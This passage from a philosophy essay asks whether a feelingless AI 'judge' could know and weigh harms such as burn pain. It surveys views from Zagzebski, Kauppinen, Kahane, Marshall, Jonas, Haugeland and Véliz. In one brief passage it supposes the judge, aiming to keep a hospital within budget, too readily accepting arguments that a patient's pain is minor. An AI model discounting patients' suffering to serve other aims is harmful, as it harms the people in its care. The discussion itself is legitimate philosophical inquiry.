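People can remain terrified of a spider that they sincerely judge to be harmless. This was originally an argument for the perceptual theory. If fear were a judgement that the spider is dangerous, these people would be contradicting themselves, but their condition seems more like a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and found that they are the same length. However, the philosopher Bennett Helm points out that seeing the lines as unequal is not irrational, whereas fearing a spider that you know to be harmless does seem to be.

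Tappolet discusses Brady's explanation of this difference, that fear wastes attention on a question the person has already settled. She objects that other emotions affect attention differently. For example, someone may feel slightly disgusted by a tiny bug in their salad while judging that there is nothing disgusting about it, and their attention may drift away from the bug.

Tappolet's own explanation is that we can change our emotional dispositions. Nobody can train themselves to see the lines as equal, but therapy or a new environment can change what someone fears. So it makes sense to expect people to work on their irrational fears, even if they can't get rid of them immediately.

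This is a good reply to Helm, but it also shows that feelings sometimes need correction from other sources. People who set out to overcome a fear of house spiders must have some other reason to think the spiders are harmless, such as what they have read or what happens to people who handle them. The judge, which has no fear to overcome, can use the same evidence.

### How a moral judgement becomes thinner

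All these arguments treat the emotion and the evaluative belief as separate. Zagzebski (2003) argues in *Emotion and Moral Judgment* that they are inseparable in the most basic moral judgements. She compares the words "nauseating" and "rude". Anything that makes me feel nauseated is nauseating to me. But a remark isn't rude just because it offends me, and it can be rude even if it offends nobody. Yet she thinks we can't fully describe what is offensive about rude behaviour without mentioning the feeling of offence. She calls concepts like rudeness "thick affective concepts", and her other examples include the pitiful, the contemptible and the brutal. In her view, seeing someone as pitiful is part of feeling pity for them, so pity is not a response to having already seen that they are pitiful.

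Zagzebski's "ground level" judgements express emotions towards something present. When someone feels pity for a woman in front of them and says "She is pitiful", the judgement is true or false, but it also involves some motivation to help. People later learn to make the same judgement without feeling pity, much as a driver who sees a stop sign's shape in the dark can tell that it is red. Zagzebski calls this process "thinning". A further step removes the word "pitiful" and leaves judgements such as "I should do something to help her".

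Thinning lets people discuss strangers, historical figures and hypothetical cases, and work out what follows from their judgements. But it also weakens their motivation to act on those judgements. Zagzebski uses this to explain why people sometimes fail to do what they think is right, or need willpower to do it. In someone who is depressed or exhausted, the motivation may disappear altogether.

The thinned judgement keeps its truth value, because "She is pitiful" attributes the same property to the woman whether or not the speaker feels pity. A faint memory of the feeling usually remains too, and Zagzebski conjectures that we could not understand the judgement without one. Judgements about what someone should do are less closely tied to feeling. Zagzebski thinks people can fully understand words like "duty" without feeling anything when they use them, although these words still classify responses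 to situations that people first learned to recognise through emotion.

The judge would have to begin with thinned judgements, since it has never made the ground-level ones. In a footnote, Zagzebski considers a similar case, an amoral person who never learned the ground-level concepts. She allows that such a person may know how to use words like "right" and "wrong", but says one may doubt whether the person really understands them. She says even less about "bad", the word that matters most here. She suspects that the logic of "good" and "bad" differs from that of the other thin terms, but doesn't discuss how.

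The stop sign also seems to count against the claim that the judge would need a memory of the feeling. Mary, still in her black-and-white room, could work out from the sign's shape that it is red as well as anyone else could. Blaiklock (2023) raises a different problem in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*. If ground-level judgements really are judgements, they must already involve some of the understanding that Zagzebski introduces only at later stages. For example, someone who was unable to pity a person while judging that the person wasn't pitiful would hardly seem to be making a judgement at all.

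### Kauppinen's directivism

Kauppinen once defended a version of the perceptual theory, but he now thinks critics such as Brady have argued convincingly against it. On his new view, which he calls directivism, emotions primarily direct us to act. He takes this idea from the Stoics, who held that people receive impressions and then either assent to them or refuse. According to the Stoic Epictetus, even a sage turns pale when a building suddenly collapses, but refuses to agree that there is anything to fear.

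Suppose a gorilla has escaped at the zoo. According to Kauppinen, a visitor's fear contains two directives. The first is to get away, for self-protection. The second is to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as a "presumptively decisive" reason to get away, which means a reason to act on unless weighty considerations count against it. A visitor who goes along with both will want to run and will believe that the gorilla is dangerous. The fear is fitting if the gorilla's features really provide such a reason. Fear of an overfriendly poodle is not fitting, because the poodle's features provide no reason to run.

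Other emotions contain other directives. Guilt directs people to make amends in order to repair a relationship, and grief directs them to dwell on what they have lost. These emotions don't always motivate people to act. People who read about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti may feel angry but have no desire to act, because they know they can do nothing about it. Kauppinen thinks their anger still directs them to act against the enslavers.

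He then argues that we need feelings to grasp value fully. In his sense, someone grasps a property only if their experience reveals what it is to have it, as seeing a tomato can reveal what it is to be red. Values are connected to reasons for action, and they are positive or negative. So an experience can reveal a value only if it is also positive or negative and directs us to do something. The only such experiences he can think of are emotions and similar feelings, such as attraction and aversion. He tentatively suggests that we grasp that something is simply bad for us by feeling averse to it.

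This is how Kauppinen explains the case of Jean, who knows that stealing the boy's coin is wrong but fully appreciates this only that night. Jean's guilt directs him to make amends, so he searches desperately for the boy to return the coin, but can't find him. His shame directs him to change his whole way of life. Kauppinen adds that Jean might have done the same things in the mood in which people do their taxes. He would still have known that the theft was wrong and acted on that knowledge, but he would not have grasped its wrongness.

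One objection is that Jean might have grasped the wrongness first, without emotion, and wept as a result. Kauppinen replies that values are so unlike other properties that an emotionally neutral experience could not reveal them. This reply will persuade only those who already agree that grasping a value requires an experience that reveals it, which Kauppinen largely assumes. The change in Jean that night might also be partly a change in what he is paying attention to, since in Kauppinen's telling he at first *chooses to ignore* the fact that he is doing wrong.

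Kauppinen does not rely on emotions to justify evaluative beliefs, and he allows that people can know that something is wrong without feeling it. So even if he is right about how emotions help us grasp value, the judge could know that a night of burn pain is bad.

### What the judge would get wrong without grasp

Kauppinen thinks that if psychopaths can't feel guilt, they may still know that they have wronged someone, but they will struggle to grasp why certain harmful acts are ruled out regardless of what one wants. He predicts that they will therefore make mistakes in unfamiliar cases. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people who can't feel guilt could not learn to extend their knowledge to new cases in some other way.

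Blaiklock allows that a being without emotions might be able to apply evaluative concepts correctly, and even to understand that grief is appropriate after a death. But it could not fully understand *why* grief is appropriate. Blaiklock thinks that people who have never felt grief can sometimes understand this by imagining grief, but only because they can draw on other emotions. The judge has no emotions to draw on, so its understanding would be limited, but that alone would not make its verdicts wrong.

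Kauppinen also thinks that grasp makes it harder to rationalise. A commander may know that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity to a million enemy civilians, but still look for a loophole or exaggerate the military advantage. This would be harder if the commander vividly felt how wrong it was. A lack of grasp could therefore distort the weighing itself. Kauppinen's commander is also angry with the enemy, but the judge would never be angry, so the danger would come from its other aims. If it also wanted to keep the hospital within its budget, it might be too quick to accept arguments that a patient's pain was not so bad, and it would have no feeling to hold it back.

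Feelings are less helpful when many people are involved. Kauppinen cites an experiment by Kogut and Ritov (2005) in which people were willing to donate more to treat one named child than to treat a group of eight. He concludes that most of us struggle to grasp how much worse it is for many people to suffer than for one. The judge would be at little disadvantage in such cases, because people with feelings don't grasp the difference well either, and their sympathy for the one child may lead them to choose wrongly.

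Even when only a few people are suffering, grasping each harm may not be enough to know how to weigh them. An anaesthetist who felt for everyone involved would have a reason to go to the burns ward that would be decisive if nothing counted against it, and a reason of the same kind to go to the patients with backache. The anaesthetist would learn from a stronger aversion to the burn pain that it was worse than a backache, but might not learn how many backaches it outweighed.

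## Whether the badness of pain can be known without feeling pain

Unlike the anaesthetist, the judge has never felt pain. Guy Kahane's "normative knowledge argument" suggests that this might leave the judge ignorant of something about reasons. In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2010) asks what happens when someone who has never felt pain first feels it. In Mørch's version, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mary was born unable to feel pain but knows everything that physical science can teach about it. She invents a cure, takes it, and then badly burns her hand.

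### Kahane's argument

We can set out the argument in four steps.

1. Before the accident, Mary knows everything about pain that she could learn without feeling it. For example, she knows that people in pain want it to stop, and that she would too.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns something new about reasons: why pain is bad, and why we should not inflict it on others.
3. If pain gave people reasons only because they want it to stop, Mary would already have known about those reasons.
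4. So pain does not give people reasons only because they want it to stop.

Kahane uses the argument to attack internalism, the view that people's reasons depend on their own motivations. He thinks it is also a problem for other theories in which reasons and value come from our attitudes.

A subjectivist, who thinks that reasons come from desires, could answer that the burn gives Mary a new desire and therefore a new reason. But Mary seems to learn about more than her present situation, since she will probably now think she had a reason to keep her hand off the stove last week, when she didn't care either way. Some subjectivists have a better answer. They say that reasons depend on what people *would* want if they were fully informed, and someone who doesn't know what pain is like is not fully informed. Even on their view, though, Mary learns something about reasons when she is hurt, which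 is the part of the argument that matters for the judge.

The argument supports the acquaintance view only if Mary learns *that* pain is bad, and nobody could know this without having felt pain. In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee reads Kahane as arguing for something this strong. But if, as Mørch reports the argument, Mary learns only *why* pain is bad, she may have known for years that it is bad. If she had read the same memoirs as the judge, she would be more likely to think, when burned, that she now understood what the memoirists meant than that pain was bad after all.

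Lee's main claim is that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like can know that it is bad. He suggests that readers who doubt this press a hand against a hot skillet for several seconds and then ask themselves again. This makes feeling pain one way to find out that it is bad, but there could be others. Lee thinks that someone who understood pain only as a state with certain causes and effects arguably couldn't work out that it is bad just by thinking about it. That seems right, but such a person might still learn it from someone else, as most of us can learn from a mathematician that a difficult theorem is true even though we couldn't work it out ourselves.

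Feeling pain gives Mary a way to check what she reads that the judge lacks. Suppose every book in her room said that pain is delightful and that burned people scream for joy. She would know the books were wrong as soon as she burned her hand. The judge, given the same books, might go on believing them. So its knowledge is less secure than hers, but people can know things from honest sources even though dishonest ones would have fooled them.

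Someone might argue that pain is bad because of how it feels, so only those who know how it feels can know that it is bad. There are good arguments for the premise. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, imagines Stan, who is calmly awaiting a painless death and watching his last sunset. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, which hurts intensely for a moment, and he misses the sun slipping below the horizon. In another, a rustle in the bushes makes him miss the same moment. The stone neither injures nor upsets him, yet the first evening seems slightly worse for him. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, claims that we can't make sense of someone having exactly the experience we have in agony without that experience being bad.

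But it doesn't follow that only those who know how pain feels can know that it is bad. Cyanide is deadly because of what it does inside cells, but people who know nothing about cells know that it is deadly. If the judge counted only damage, distress and interrupted plans, it would be wrong about Stan, but it could correct this mistake by reading Bain.

### What Mary might gain instead of a new fact

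Philosophers who deny that Mary learns a new fact about colour must explain what she gains instead, and their answers also apply to pain. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that she gains abilities, and Lewis mentions recognising an experience, imagining it and predicting one's own behaviour. For example, someone who knows what Vegemite tastes like can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

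On this account, Mary learns no new truth about badness from the burn. Either she could already know that pain is bad, or there was no such fact to know. Mørch suggests that her new abilities might be "prescriptive or expressive", which could include being able to condemn cruelty with real feeling. The judge would then lack a skill rather than a piece of knowledge. Lacking it might still be a disadvantage, because imagining a night of burn pain is one way to estimate how bad it will be.

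Brian Loar and David Papineau think instead that Mary comes to think of a known fact in a new way. Mørch discusses John Perry's story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess, until he noticed the torn sack in his own trolley. Learning that John Perry was making a mess would not have made him stop unless he also knew that he was John Perry. So how someone thinks of a fact can greatly affect what they do. If the burn changes Mary in a similar way, the judge knows the same fact about pain as she does, but may not think of it in the way that moves people to help.

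But Lee points out that someone who thinks of pain only as a certain brain state can't tell from that alone that anything bad is happening. So the judge might have to learn from others that the state is bad, whereas Mary can now tell for herself.

Earl Conee and Michael Tye say that Mary becomes acquainted with red but does not learn a truth about it. By the same reasoning, the burn acquaints her with pain, but she could already have known that pain is bad. Atiq adds that the sensation can be evidence for this. Mary would then have better evidence for something she already knew, like someone who had heard that it was raining and now looks out of the window.

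On all these accounts, the judge can know that pain is bad, if anyone can. Kahane might object that they leave out how directly we encounter the badness. Chalmers wrote that we can deny moral facts because they don't force themselves on us, and Kahane replied that the badness of pain does seem to. That may be true for people in pain, but others could learn the same fact in a less forceful way.

Mørch argues that pain also teaches us why people avoid it, and that neither new abilities nor new ways of thinking can account for this. She imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps barefoot on a nail, she can immediately predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some other reason not to. The judge would need many observations to reach the same conclusion. But the judge could make those observations in a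 hospital, and might then predict what patients will do as accurately as Maya, differing only in understanding it less well.

### Atiq on sharing another person's suffering

Mary learns from her own pain. Atiq considers acquaintance with another person's suffering, by which he means a particular pain together with a particular felt aversion to it. He argues that if the nurse on the burns ward were directly aware of both in a patient, the nurse would necessarily have some motivation to relieve the pain. Nothing about the aversion marks it as the patient's, so the nurse would feel it as their own, and just as strongly. In support, he asks us to conceive of two people who share a brain and have the very same headache. Each could feel it as their own without knowing that anyone else felt it.

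The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are connected by a band of neural tissue, come close to a case of someone being aware of pain without being hurt by it. When one is hurt, both cry. But after a fall while sledging, Krista reported that she had felt her sister's pain and that it hadn't hurt her. Atiq thinks it more likely that the connection didn't carry the whole feeling than that Krista was fully aware of the pain and unmoved by it, though he is not sure what to make of the case.

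Even if Krista was fully aware of the pain, this wouldn't refute Atiq's claim, which is about someone who also shares the aversion. But that makes the claim less surprising. Anyone who feels an aversion is averse to something, so most of the conclusion follows from including the aversion in the definition of suffering.

The nurse could also escape the feeling by cutting the connection instead of helping the patient. Atiq replies that this would be like refusing to believe an unwelcome truth. A person with enough "intellectual courage" would keep the knowledge and make it easier to bear by relieving the patient's pain. This reply works only if the nurse wants to keep the knowledge.

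Such acquaintance is probably out of reach, so Atiq treats empathy as the next best thing. Empathic distress is unpleasant, as real acquaintance would be, and it can seem to acquaint us directly with what the other person feels. Atiq thinks that someone who took an anti-empathy pill while the other person went on suffering would show the same weakness as a wishful thinker.

The judge feels no distress, so it has nothing that approximates acquaintance and cannot be brave in this way. If it is indifferent to the patients, Atiq can explain why. But he allows that people who have felt only their own pain may know truths about other people's pain, perhaps including truths about its value. He is trying to explain why people don't care, and someone may not care about a harm they know is bad.

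### Marshall on compassion

Colin Marshall thinks compassion can do more than approximate the knowledge we want. In *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018), he argues that it puts us "in touch" with another creature's pain. In one example, Rahman and Rupert come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who wants to help, while Rupert watches with cool curiosity. Both can know that the wombat is in pain, but Marshall thinks that only Rahman's experience of the wombat reveals its pain, and that Rupert is missing something about the world.

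In *Lockean Empathy*, Marshall (2016) holds that Rahman's distress reveals the wombat's pain because the distress resembles the pain. Marshall takes this idea from John Locke, who thought that our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of things, but our ideas of colour resemble nothing in the things themselves. Marshall also treats pains as commands. The wombat's pain commands it to stop what is happening to its leg, and Rahman's distress commands him to stop the same thing.

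Resemblance alone is not enough. Marshall imagines Ruphurt, who sees the wombat and feels excruciating pain in his healthy leg. This pain is more like the wombat's than Rahman's distress is, but Marshall says it doesn't put Ruphurt in touch with the wombat, because it presents his own leg as hurting and not the wombat's. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why Ruphurt couldn't also believe that the wombat feels like *this*. Ruphurt would then apparently know at least as much about the wombat's pain as Rahman, without being moved to help.

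The review also gives reasons to doubt that compassion resembles pain. It cites studies finding that the emotions that lead people to help are often slightly pleasant. According to the review, some brain studies found overlap between feeling pain and witnessing it, but later work found little shared circuitry. If that is right, a compassionate nurse might help a patient very well without feeling anything much like the patient's pain.

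On Marshall's view, the judge could know that pain is bad without feeling it. Blanchard, who also reviewed the book, points out that someone without compassion might know that a person is in pain, and even that they ought to prevent it. Marshall says that something is objectively bad if anyone who was in touch with it would feel averse to it. The judge could learn from others that this is true of burn pain, without being in touch with anything itself, though it would still lack a kind of grasp.

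It is harder to say how compassion would help us weigh harms. According to Blanchard, Marshall holds that someone in touch with two headaches of unequal intensity is better in touch with the pair if they prefer to relieve the worse one. When many people are suffering, he thinks we can scale down our compassion for each of them by the same proportion. If that worked, the ratio of 10 to 2 between a night of burn pain and a night of backache would stay the same, as it would if the weight of every harm were halved. But people who give more to help one named child than to help eight are not scaling down in proportion. In *Empathy vs Compassion*, Bollen and Marshall (2024) also say that compassion never involves reflecting on how well one's reaction matches what the other person feels. An error of proportion could therefore go unnoticed unless something else corrected it.

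### Using one's own pain as a standard

If nobody is acquainted with anyone else's pain, then people already judge harms to others without such acquaintance. So we can't dismiss a judge to which nothing matters merely because it isn't acquainted with the sufferer's pain.

The best reply is that the nurse's own pain provides a standard for judging the patient's. As Atiq notes, two people can have different pains that feel exactly alike, so a nurse who remembers a scald may know what a patient's scald is like. This gives the nurse an advantage over the judge, even though neither can feel the patient's own pain.

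But someone who has never seen a metre rule can still know that one plank is five times as long as another, if reliable people have compared them. In the same way, the judge could learn from people who have had both how a night of severe burn pain compares with a night of backache. A nurse who has had only backaches and minor scalds must also rely on these people, or guess. Personal standards also vary, so a nurse who has had kidney stones may think little of a patient's backache. Lee claims only that knowing what an experience is like tells us *approximately* how good or bad it is, and an approximation may not be enough to decide between one burn patient and four patients with backache.

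The reply also raises the question of how long someone who has felt pain continues to meet the standard. Suppose Mary's cure wears off the day after her accident and she never feels pain again. If acquaintance is limited to the moment of experience, as Tye thinks, she loses it as soon as the burn stops hurting. But she doesn't seem to forget what pain is like. In a note criticising Marshall, Atiq says knowing what pain is like may depend on having felt it before, but doesn't seem to require feeling it now. So if Mary needed only the lesson in Kahane's argument, one burn may well have been enough. If she also needs to be in touch with the pain of others, as Marshall thinks, she must keep responding to them with compassion, and remembering what pain is like isn't enough for that.

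She would also learn little from one burn about nausea, panic or ten years of depression. Hardly anyone has felt all the harms they may have to judge, and we don't usually think that a midwife must have given birth. Defenders of the acquaintance view therefore have to let people extend what they have felt to what they haven't. The judge has nothing to extend, which is a difference in kind, but the nurse who has never been badly burned also has to rely largely on description to understand bad burns.

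### Harms that nobody feels

Kahane's argument depends on a first experience of the harm, but some harms are never experienced. Nobody finds out what it is like to be dead. A girl whose school never tells her about a scholarship may not miss it. A father may treasure letters he believes are from his daughter, not knowing that she stopped writing years ago and that a neighbour forges them. Most people would think that something bad has happened to him, but he couldn't discover it by examining his feelings.

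Some philosophers hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad, partly because they think our beliefs about these are less open to doubt than our other beliefs about value. They can still say that death is bad when it deprives someone of pleasure, and that we know this because we know what pleasure is like. But they have to deny that the letters harm the father unless the deception makes his life less pleasant.

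Marshall can say more about this case, because he thinks compassion can put us in touch with desires as well as pains and pleasures. The father wants to hear from his daughter, and someone could respond compassionately to this desire. But they would also need to know that the letters are forgeries, which they couldn't learn from his feelings or their own. If he finds out, he will be hurt, but it seems he'll be hurt because the deception was already bad. Atiq limits his account to suffering, and says it is not clear that the duty not to lie is best explained by the suffering lies cause.

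Lee also limits his claim to the value of experiences, and suggests that some other things may be valuable only because we value them. If so, the judge might find it easier to recognize unfelt harms than felt ones. It would need to know only what people care about to find out whether being deceived is bad, and not what anything feels like.

Weighing harms also means counting those that nobody feels. Suppose the anaesthetist could go either to the burns ward or to a sleeping patient who has a small chance of dying painlessly before morning. Having been burned would help someone appreciate what is at stake on the burns ward, but not what the sleeping patient might lose. It might even lead them to give the pain too much weight and the patient's lost years of life too little, because they could imagine only the pain.

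## Whether only a vulnerable being can recognise what matters

Unlike the sleeping patient, who feels nothing but has a life to lose, the judge may have nothing to lose. Defenders of the stakes view think this would stop it from recognising what matters to anyone else.

Much of the stakes view comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. Jonas thought that things matter to living beings because they have to keep themselves alive and can fail. He also thought that only living beings can recognise that things matter to others. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

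### Why things matter to organisms

Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an organism constantly replaces its matter, so it lasts only as long as it keeps taking in food, getting rid of waste and repairing itself. As Hverven and Netland explain in *Projection or encounter?* (2021), Jonas identifies the organism with the form that this activity maintains. Since the activity can always fail, he concludes that every organism, even a single cell, is concerned with its own existence. A cell shows concern in his sense just by striving to stay alive, and he doesn't mean that it worries. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he had already written to his wife that a living thing feels itself in whatever affects it.

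Enactivists, who think that minds depend on the activity of living bodies, took up this idea. Sugar, which a physicist would describe as one molecule among many, is food to a bacterium that needs it. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela connected Jonas's account with autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself. Ezequiel Di Paolo then argued that for anything to matter to an organism, the organism must not only produce itself but also be able to adjust how it deals with its surroundings. A candle flame keeps its form while matter passes through it, but there is no evidence so far that it can adjust what it does in order to keep burning.

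### The god who cannot see life

Jonas imagines a god who is a perfect mathematician and knows the world only as matter in space. The physicist Adam Frank, in *Why organisms are more than machines*, retells the story with the god following every particle in the universe as they gather into rocks, stars and animals and later disperse. The god can predict where each particle will go. Yet Jonas thinks it would miss life itself, because it could not tell from its calculations that an animal is an individual with concerns of its own. It could trace the light entering a hare's eye and every signal that follows, but it would not know that the hare sees. Since mortals know that seeing exists, Jonas concludes that a purely mathematical description of the world leaves something out.

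Frank asks whether the god could tell a living body from a fresh corpse, since the state of the atoms at any one moment does not show whether a body is alive. A god that knows every moment could tell them apart by comparing moments, because the living body goes on repairing its cells while the corpse decays. It could also predict that a hare will run from a fox, and that the hare's cells will stop repairing themselves if the fox catches it. If Jonas is right, the god could not work out that being caught would be bad for the hare.

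Jonas writes that "life can be known only by life." He thinks we can recognise a hare's running as an attempt to escape because we are alive ourselves, and our experience of having a body prepares us to see it that way.

The god in the story has no body and no experiences, cannot die, and has never talked to anyone, so the story does not show which of these limitations keeps it from recognising what matters. Jonas's example of sight suggests that experience matters more than vulnerability, since an immortal being with working eyes would know about seeing. The god's lack of conversation could also be the reason, since the judge has heard from patients what they feel and what they are afraid of losing.

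Critics such as Renaud Barbaras object that if the god can't find purpose in matter, neither can we, so Jonas must be projecting human purposes onto other organisms. Hverven and Netland answer by citing a later essay in which Jonas denies that we first inspect our own minds and then reason by analogy to others. He thinks we come to know our own minds through dealing with other people. He also thinks that animals display what they feel, and that a creature can recognise aggression in the eyes or posture of another species. Hverven and Netland admit that Jonas isn't consistent, since he also wrote that we know about excitement only by witnessing it in ourselves.

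This defence seems to weaken the claim that only life can know life. If animals display what matters to them, an attentive observer to which nothing matters might learn from those displays. Jonas could answer that only living creatures are receptive to them. A hare has good reason to notice what a fox is about to do, and such reasons would explain why living things are good at noticing such displays, but they don't explain why nothing else could learn to notice them.

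Evan Thompson takes up Jonas's claim in *Mind in Life* (2007), writing that the inwardness of other organisms is "disclosable to us because we ourselves are living beings" who experience our own bodies at first hand. This explains how humans come to know about that inwardness, but leaves open whether a different kind of being could learn of it in another way. Thompson also appeals to the experience of having a body rather than to the danger of losing it.

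Relying on our own case can also mislead us about other animals. Hverven and Netland argue that Jonas treats other animals as humans with something missing, and so overlooks the freedom an eagle has in flight. Someone who judged the eagle's losses by their own might underestimate how much a cage harms it.

### Machines that don't give a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland, discussing what it takes to understand a story, wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* repeat his example of a woman whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" lowered her jeans to free it, and passers-by applauded. German has different words for "sheepish" in the sense of stupid and in the sense of bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose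 the right one only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment, and that this required a sense of self that could be embarrassed too.

Haugeland also uses a fable about harm. A snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off its tail. He later brings the snake sweetmeats and suggests that they are now even, but the snake replies that he will never forget the loss of his son, and it will never forget the loss of its tail. Haugeland thinks readers have to be personally involved to understand such a story.

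The stakes Haugeland has in mind differ from Jonas's. In a third example, Lucifer explains that he lost his place in heaven merely for suggesting, after hours of praising God, that they take turns. Haugeland thinks we get the joke because we have also tried to pass off something shameful as a small slip. Lucifer presumably can't die, but he can feel ashamed. So even if Haugeland is right, a being might understand these stories without being mortal or having a metabolism.

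Language models now easily translate stories like the one about the rat. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that they pass the other tests in Haugeland's essay, and ChatGPT, for example, correctly works out what was wet in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." But Lemelin holds that a system that doesn't care who it is cannot understand a text, or even read one. Following Heidegger, he treats care as a condition for understanding anything, not as an ability that engineers could add later. He imagines being a biologist studying cell division, who has to attend closely to the details because getting them right matters to who he is.

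If choosing the right German word doesn't show understanding, Haugeland's example doesn't support his claim, and we need another reason to believe it. The biologist needs to care about being right, but a Vulcan could care about that too, and neither has to be in danger. Having something to lose can also make people worse at finding the truth, which is why we don't let judges hear cases they have a financial interest in. A judge with nothing to lose might be careless, but might also be fairer.

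Chemero (2023) argues in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* that human minds belong to embodied, social animals. The University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023) reports his view that this is why we care about our survival and the world around us, whereas language models "don't give a damn" and don't know what their own words mean. *Large Models of What?* (2024) similarly contrasts language models with people, whose use of language is embodied and precarious.

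Chemero also points out that language models make things up and don't care whether what they produce is true. That is a good reason to check what a model tells us about a patient. But it doesn't show that the model can't know that burns are bad, since people who don't care about the truth often know it.

By contrast, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that research into the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate linguistic patterns. Someone who agrees with Haugeland could accept all this research and still say the models don't care about anything. So the research can't settle whether the models understand unless we first decide whether understanding requires caring.

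### From having stakes to knowing about them

Even if things matter only to beings that must keep themselves going and can fail, other beings might still know what matters. A surgeon whose appendix has been removed can no longer get appendicitis but still knows how dangerous it is. The surgeon has other things to lose, though, so we need to imagine an observer with nothing to lose.

If the enactivists are right, an invulnerable observer could use their theory to work out what matters to others. It could learn that an event matters to an organism if it helps or hinders the organism in keeping itself going, and if the organism can adjust to it. It could then watch a meadow during a drought and correctly conclude that the lack of water matters to the hares. The observer would know that things matter, even though they matter only to vulnerable beings. The better enactivists explain what makes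 things matter, the easier it should be for an outsider to recognise what matters.

The best reply is that an observer without stakes would never have thought of this theory. Jonas's god would find that sugar keeps a bacterium going, but also that cold keeps a snowflake going and wind keeps a fire going. All three are patterns that last longer in some conditions than in others, and the god would have no reason to think that anything is at stake for just one of them. Hverven and Netland make a related point about attempts to prove scientifically that organisms have purposes. Scientists need some idea of what would count as evidence of purpose before they can look for it, and that idea seems to come from our experience of our own purposes. Jonas thought that even materialist biologists rely on such experience, because otherwise they would not notice the living things they study. On this view,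 a being without stakes would fail to ask what matters, rather than answer wrongly.

That may be true of a god who has to start from physics, but people have already raised the question for the judge, which has read thousands of accounts of what patients feared losing and why. So the reply shows, at most, that somebody must have had something at stake before anyone could have the concept.

A defender of the stakes view could say that the judge has borrowed a word without knowing what it refers to. We could test this by giving the judge a case that nobody has described before. Suppose divers discover a worm that shields an injured segment and gives up food to avoid further damage to it. If the judge could work out that the injury probably matters to the worm and that melting doesn't matter to an icicle, and if it got most other new cases right, it would be hard to maintain that it didn't know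 what the word refers to, though it might still fail to grasp why a loss is bad.

It is also unclear how much having stakes would help by itself. A bacterium can die, but it knows nothing about what matters to other bacteria. If engineers gave the judge a body it had to keep repairing, but no feelings, it would have something to lose in Jonas's sense. Yet it is hard to see why this would help it understand a night of burn pain. The stakes view may seem plausible partly because people usually *feel* what they have at stake. If so, the view depends on something like Johnston's claim that feeling discloses value.

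### Whether consciousness makes things matter instead

Lee (2025) argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that a being can be doing well or badly if, and only if, it has the capacity for conscious experience, so he rejects even the claim that things matter only to organisms. We can sensibly ask whether one person is better off than another, but it sounds odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living. Saying that sunlight is good for plants doesn't show that plants have welfare, because people also say that alcohol is bad for the liver and that investment is good for a company, and livers and companies plausibly have no welfare.

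An enactivist could answer that plants are organisms, whereas livers and companies are not. Lee replies that a conscious AI might feel pleasure and pain without having a metabolism, and that bacteria are organisms but plausibly have no welfare. Jonas would probably dispute both examples, because he thought that inwardness began with life and that even a single cell has a little of it. But Lee only needs such an AI to be possible, and it is hard to believe that its agony wouldn't matter just because it had no metabolism.

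Lee also describes Zero, a conscious being that can experience only grey, finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and wants nothing. He argues that Zero has a welfare level of zero, much as a photon has zero electric charge, whereas the number three has no charge value at all. So on his theory a being can have a welfare level even if it could never gain or lose anything.

Lee is explaining which beings can do well or badly, not which beings can know about it. Someone might add that only conscious beings can recognise what matters, but that would need its own argument, just as Jonas's claim about knowledge does. It would rule out a zombie but not a Vulcan or an immortal being with experiences, so vulnerability would no longer be required. Consciousness isn't sufficient for this knowledge either, since Lee imagines Zero as conscious but unable to know anything.

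Which theory is right could greatly affect how the judge should weigh harms. Suppose a course of antibiotics would spare a patient a night of burn pain, with a weight of 10, but would kill ten billion bacteria. If bacteria aren't conscious and Lee is right, their deaths have no weight as harms to them. If Jonas is right that each has a tiny degree of inwardness, someone might give each death a weight of one billionth, so that together they weigh as much as the patient's pain. Jonas proposed no such sum, and few people would hesitate to give the antibiotics. But having something to lose isn't enough to know whether anything matters to a bacterium, since Jonas and Lee both had plenty to lose and disagreed.

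## What could be known about harm from description and testimony

On the description view, a being with no feelings and nothing to lose could learn all it needs to know about harms from what others say and write. Much of the recent argument over this concerns machines. A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and Carissa Véliz thinks a machine without feelings could never be one, while Jen Semler thinks it could.

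### Véliz on moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that give to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult and betray just as people do, but feel nothing. If one of them is standing on your foot and you tell it that it's hurting you, it will step off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, she thinks that a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping responds to the person's struggle only as an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

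She compares sentience to a moral laboratory inside us. When we consider an act that would injure someone, we remember what pain is like and may flinch, which helps to stop us. A being without feelings could have "values" only in the sense of a list with a number next to each item. She concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that beings that cannot value cannot act for moral reasons.

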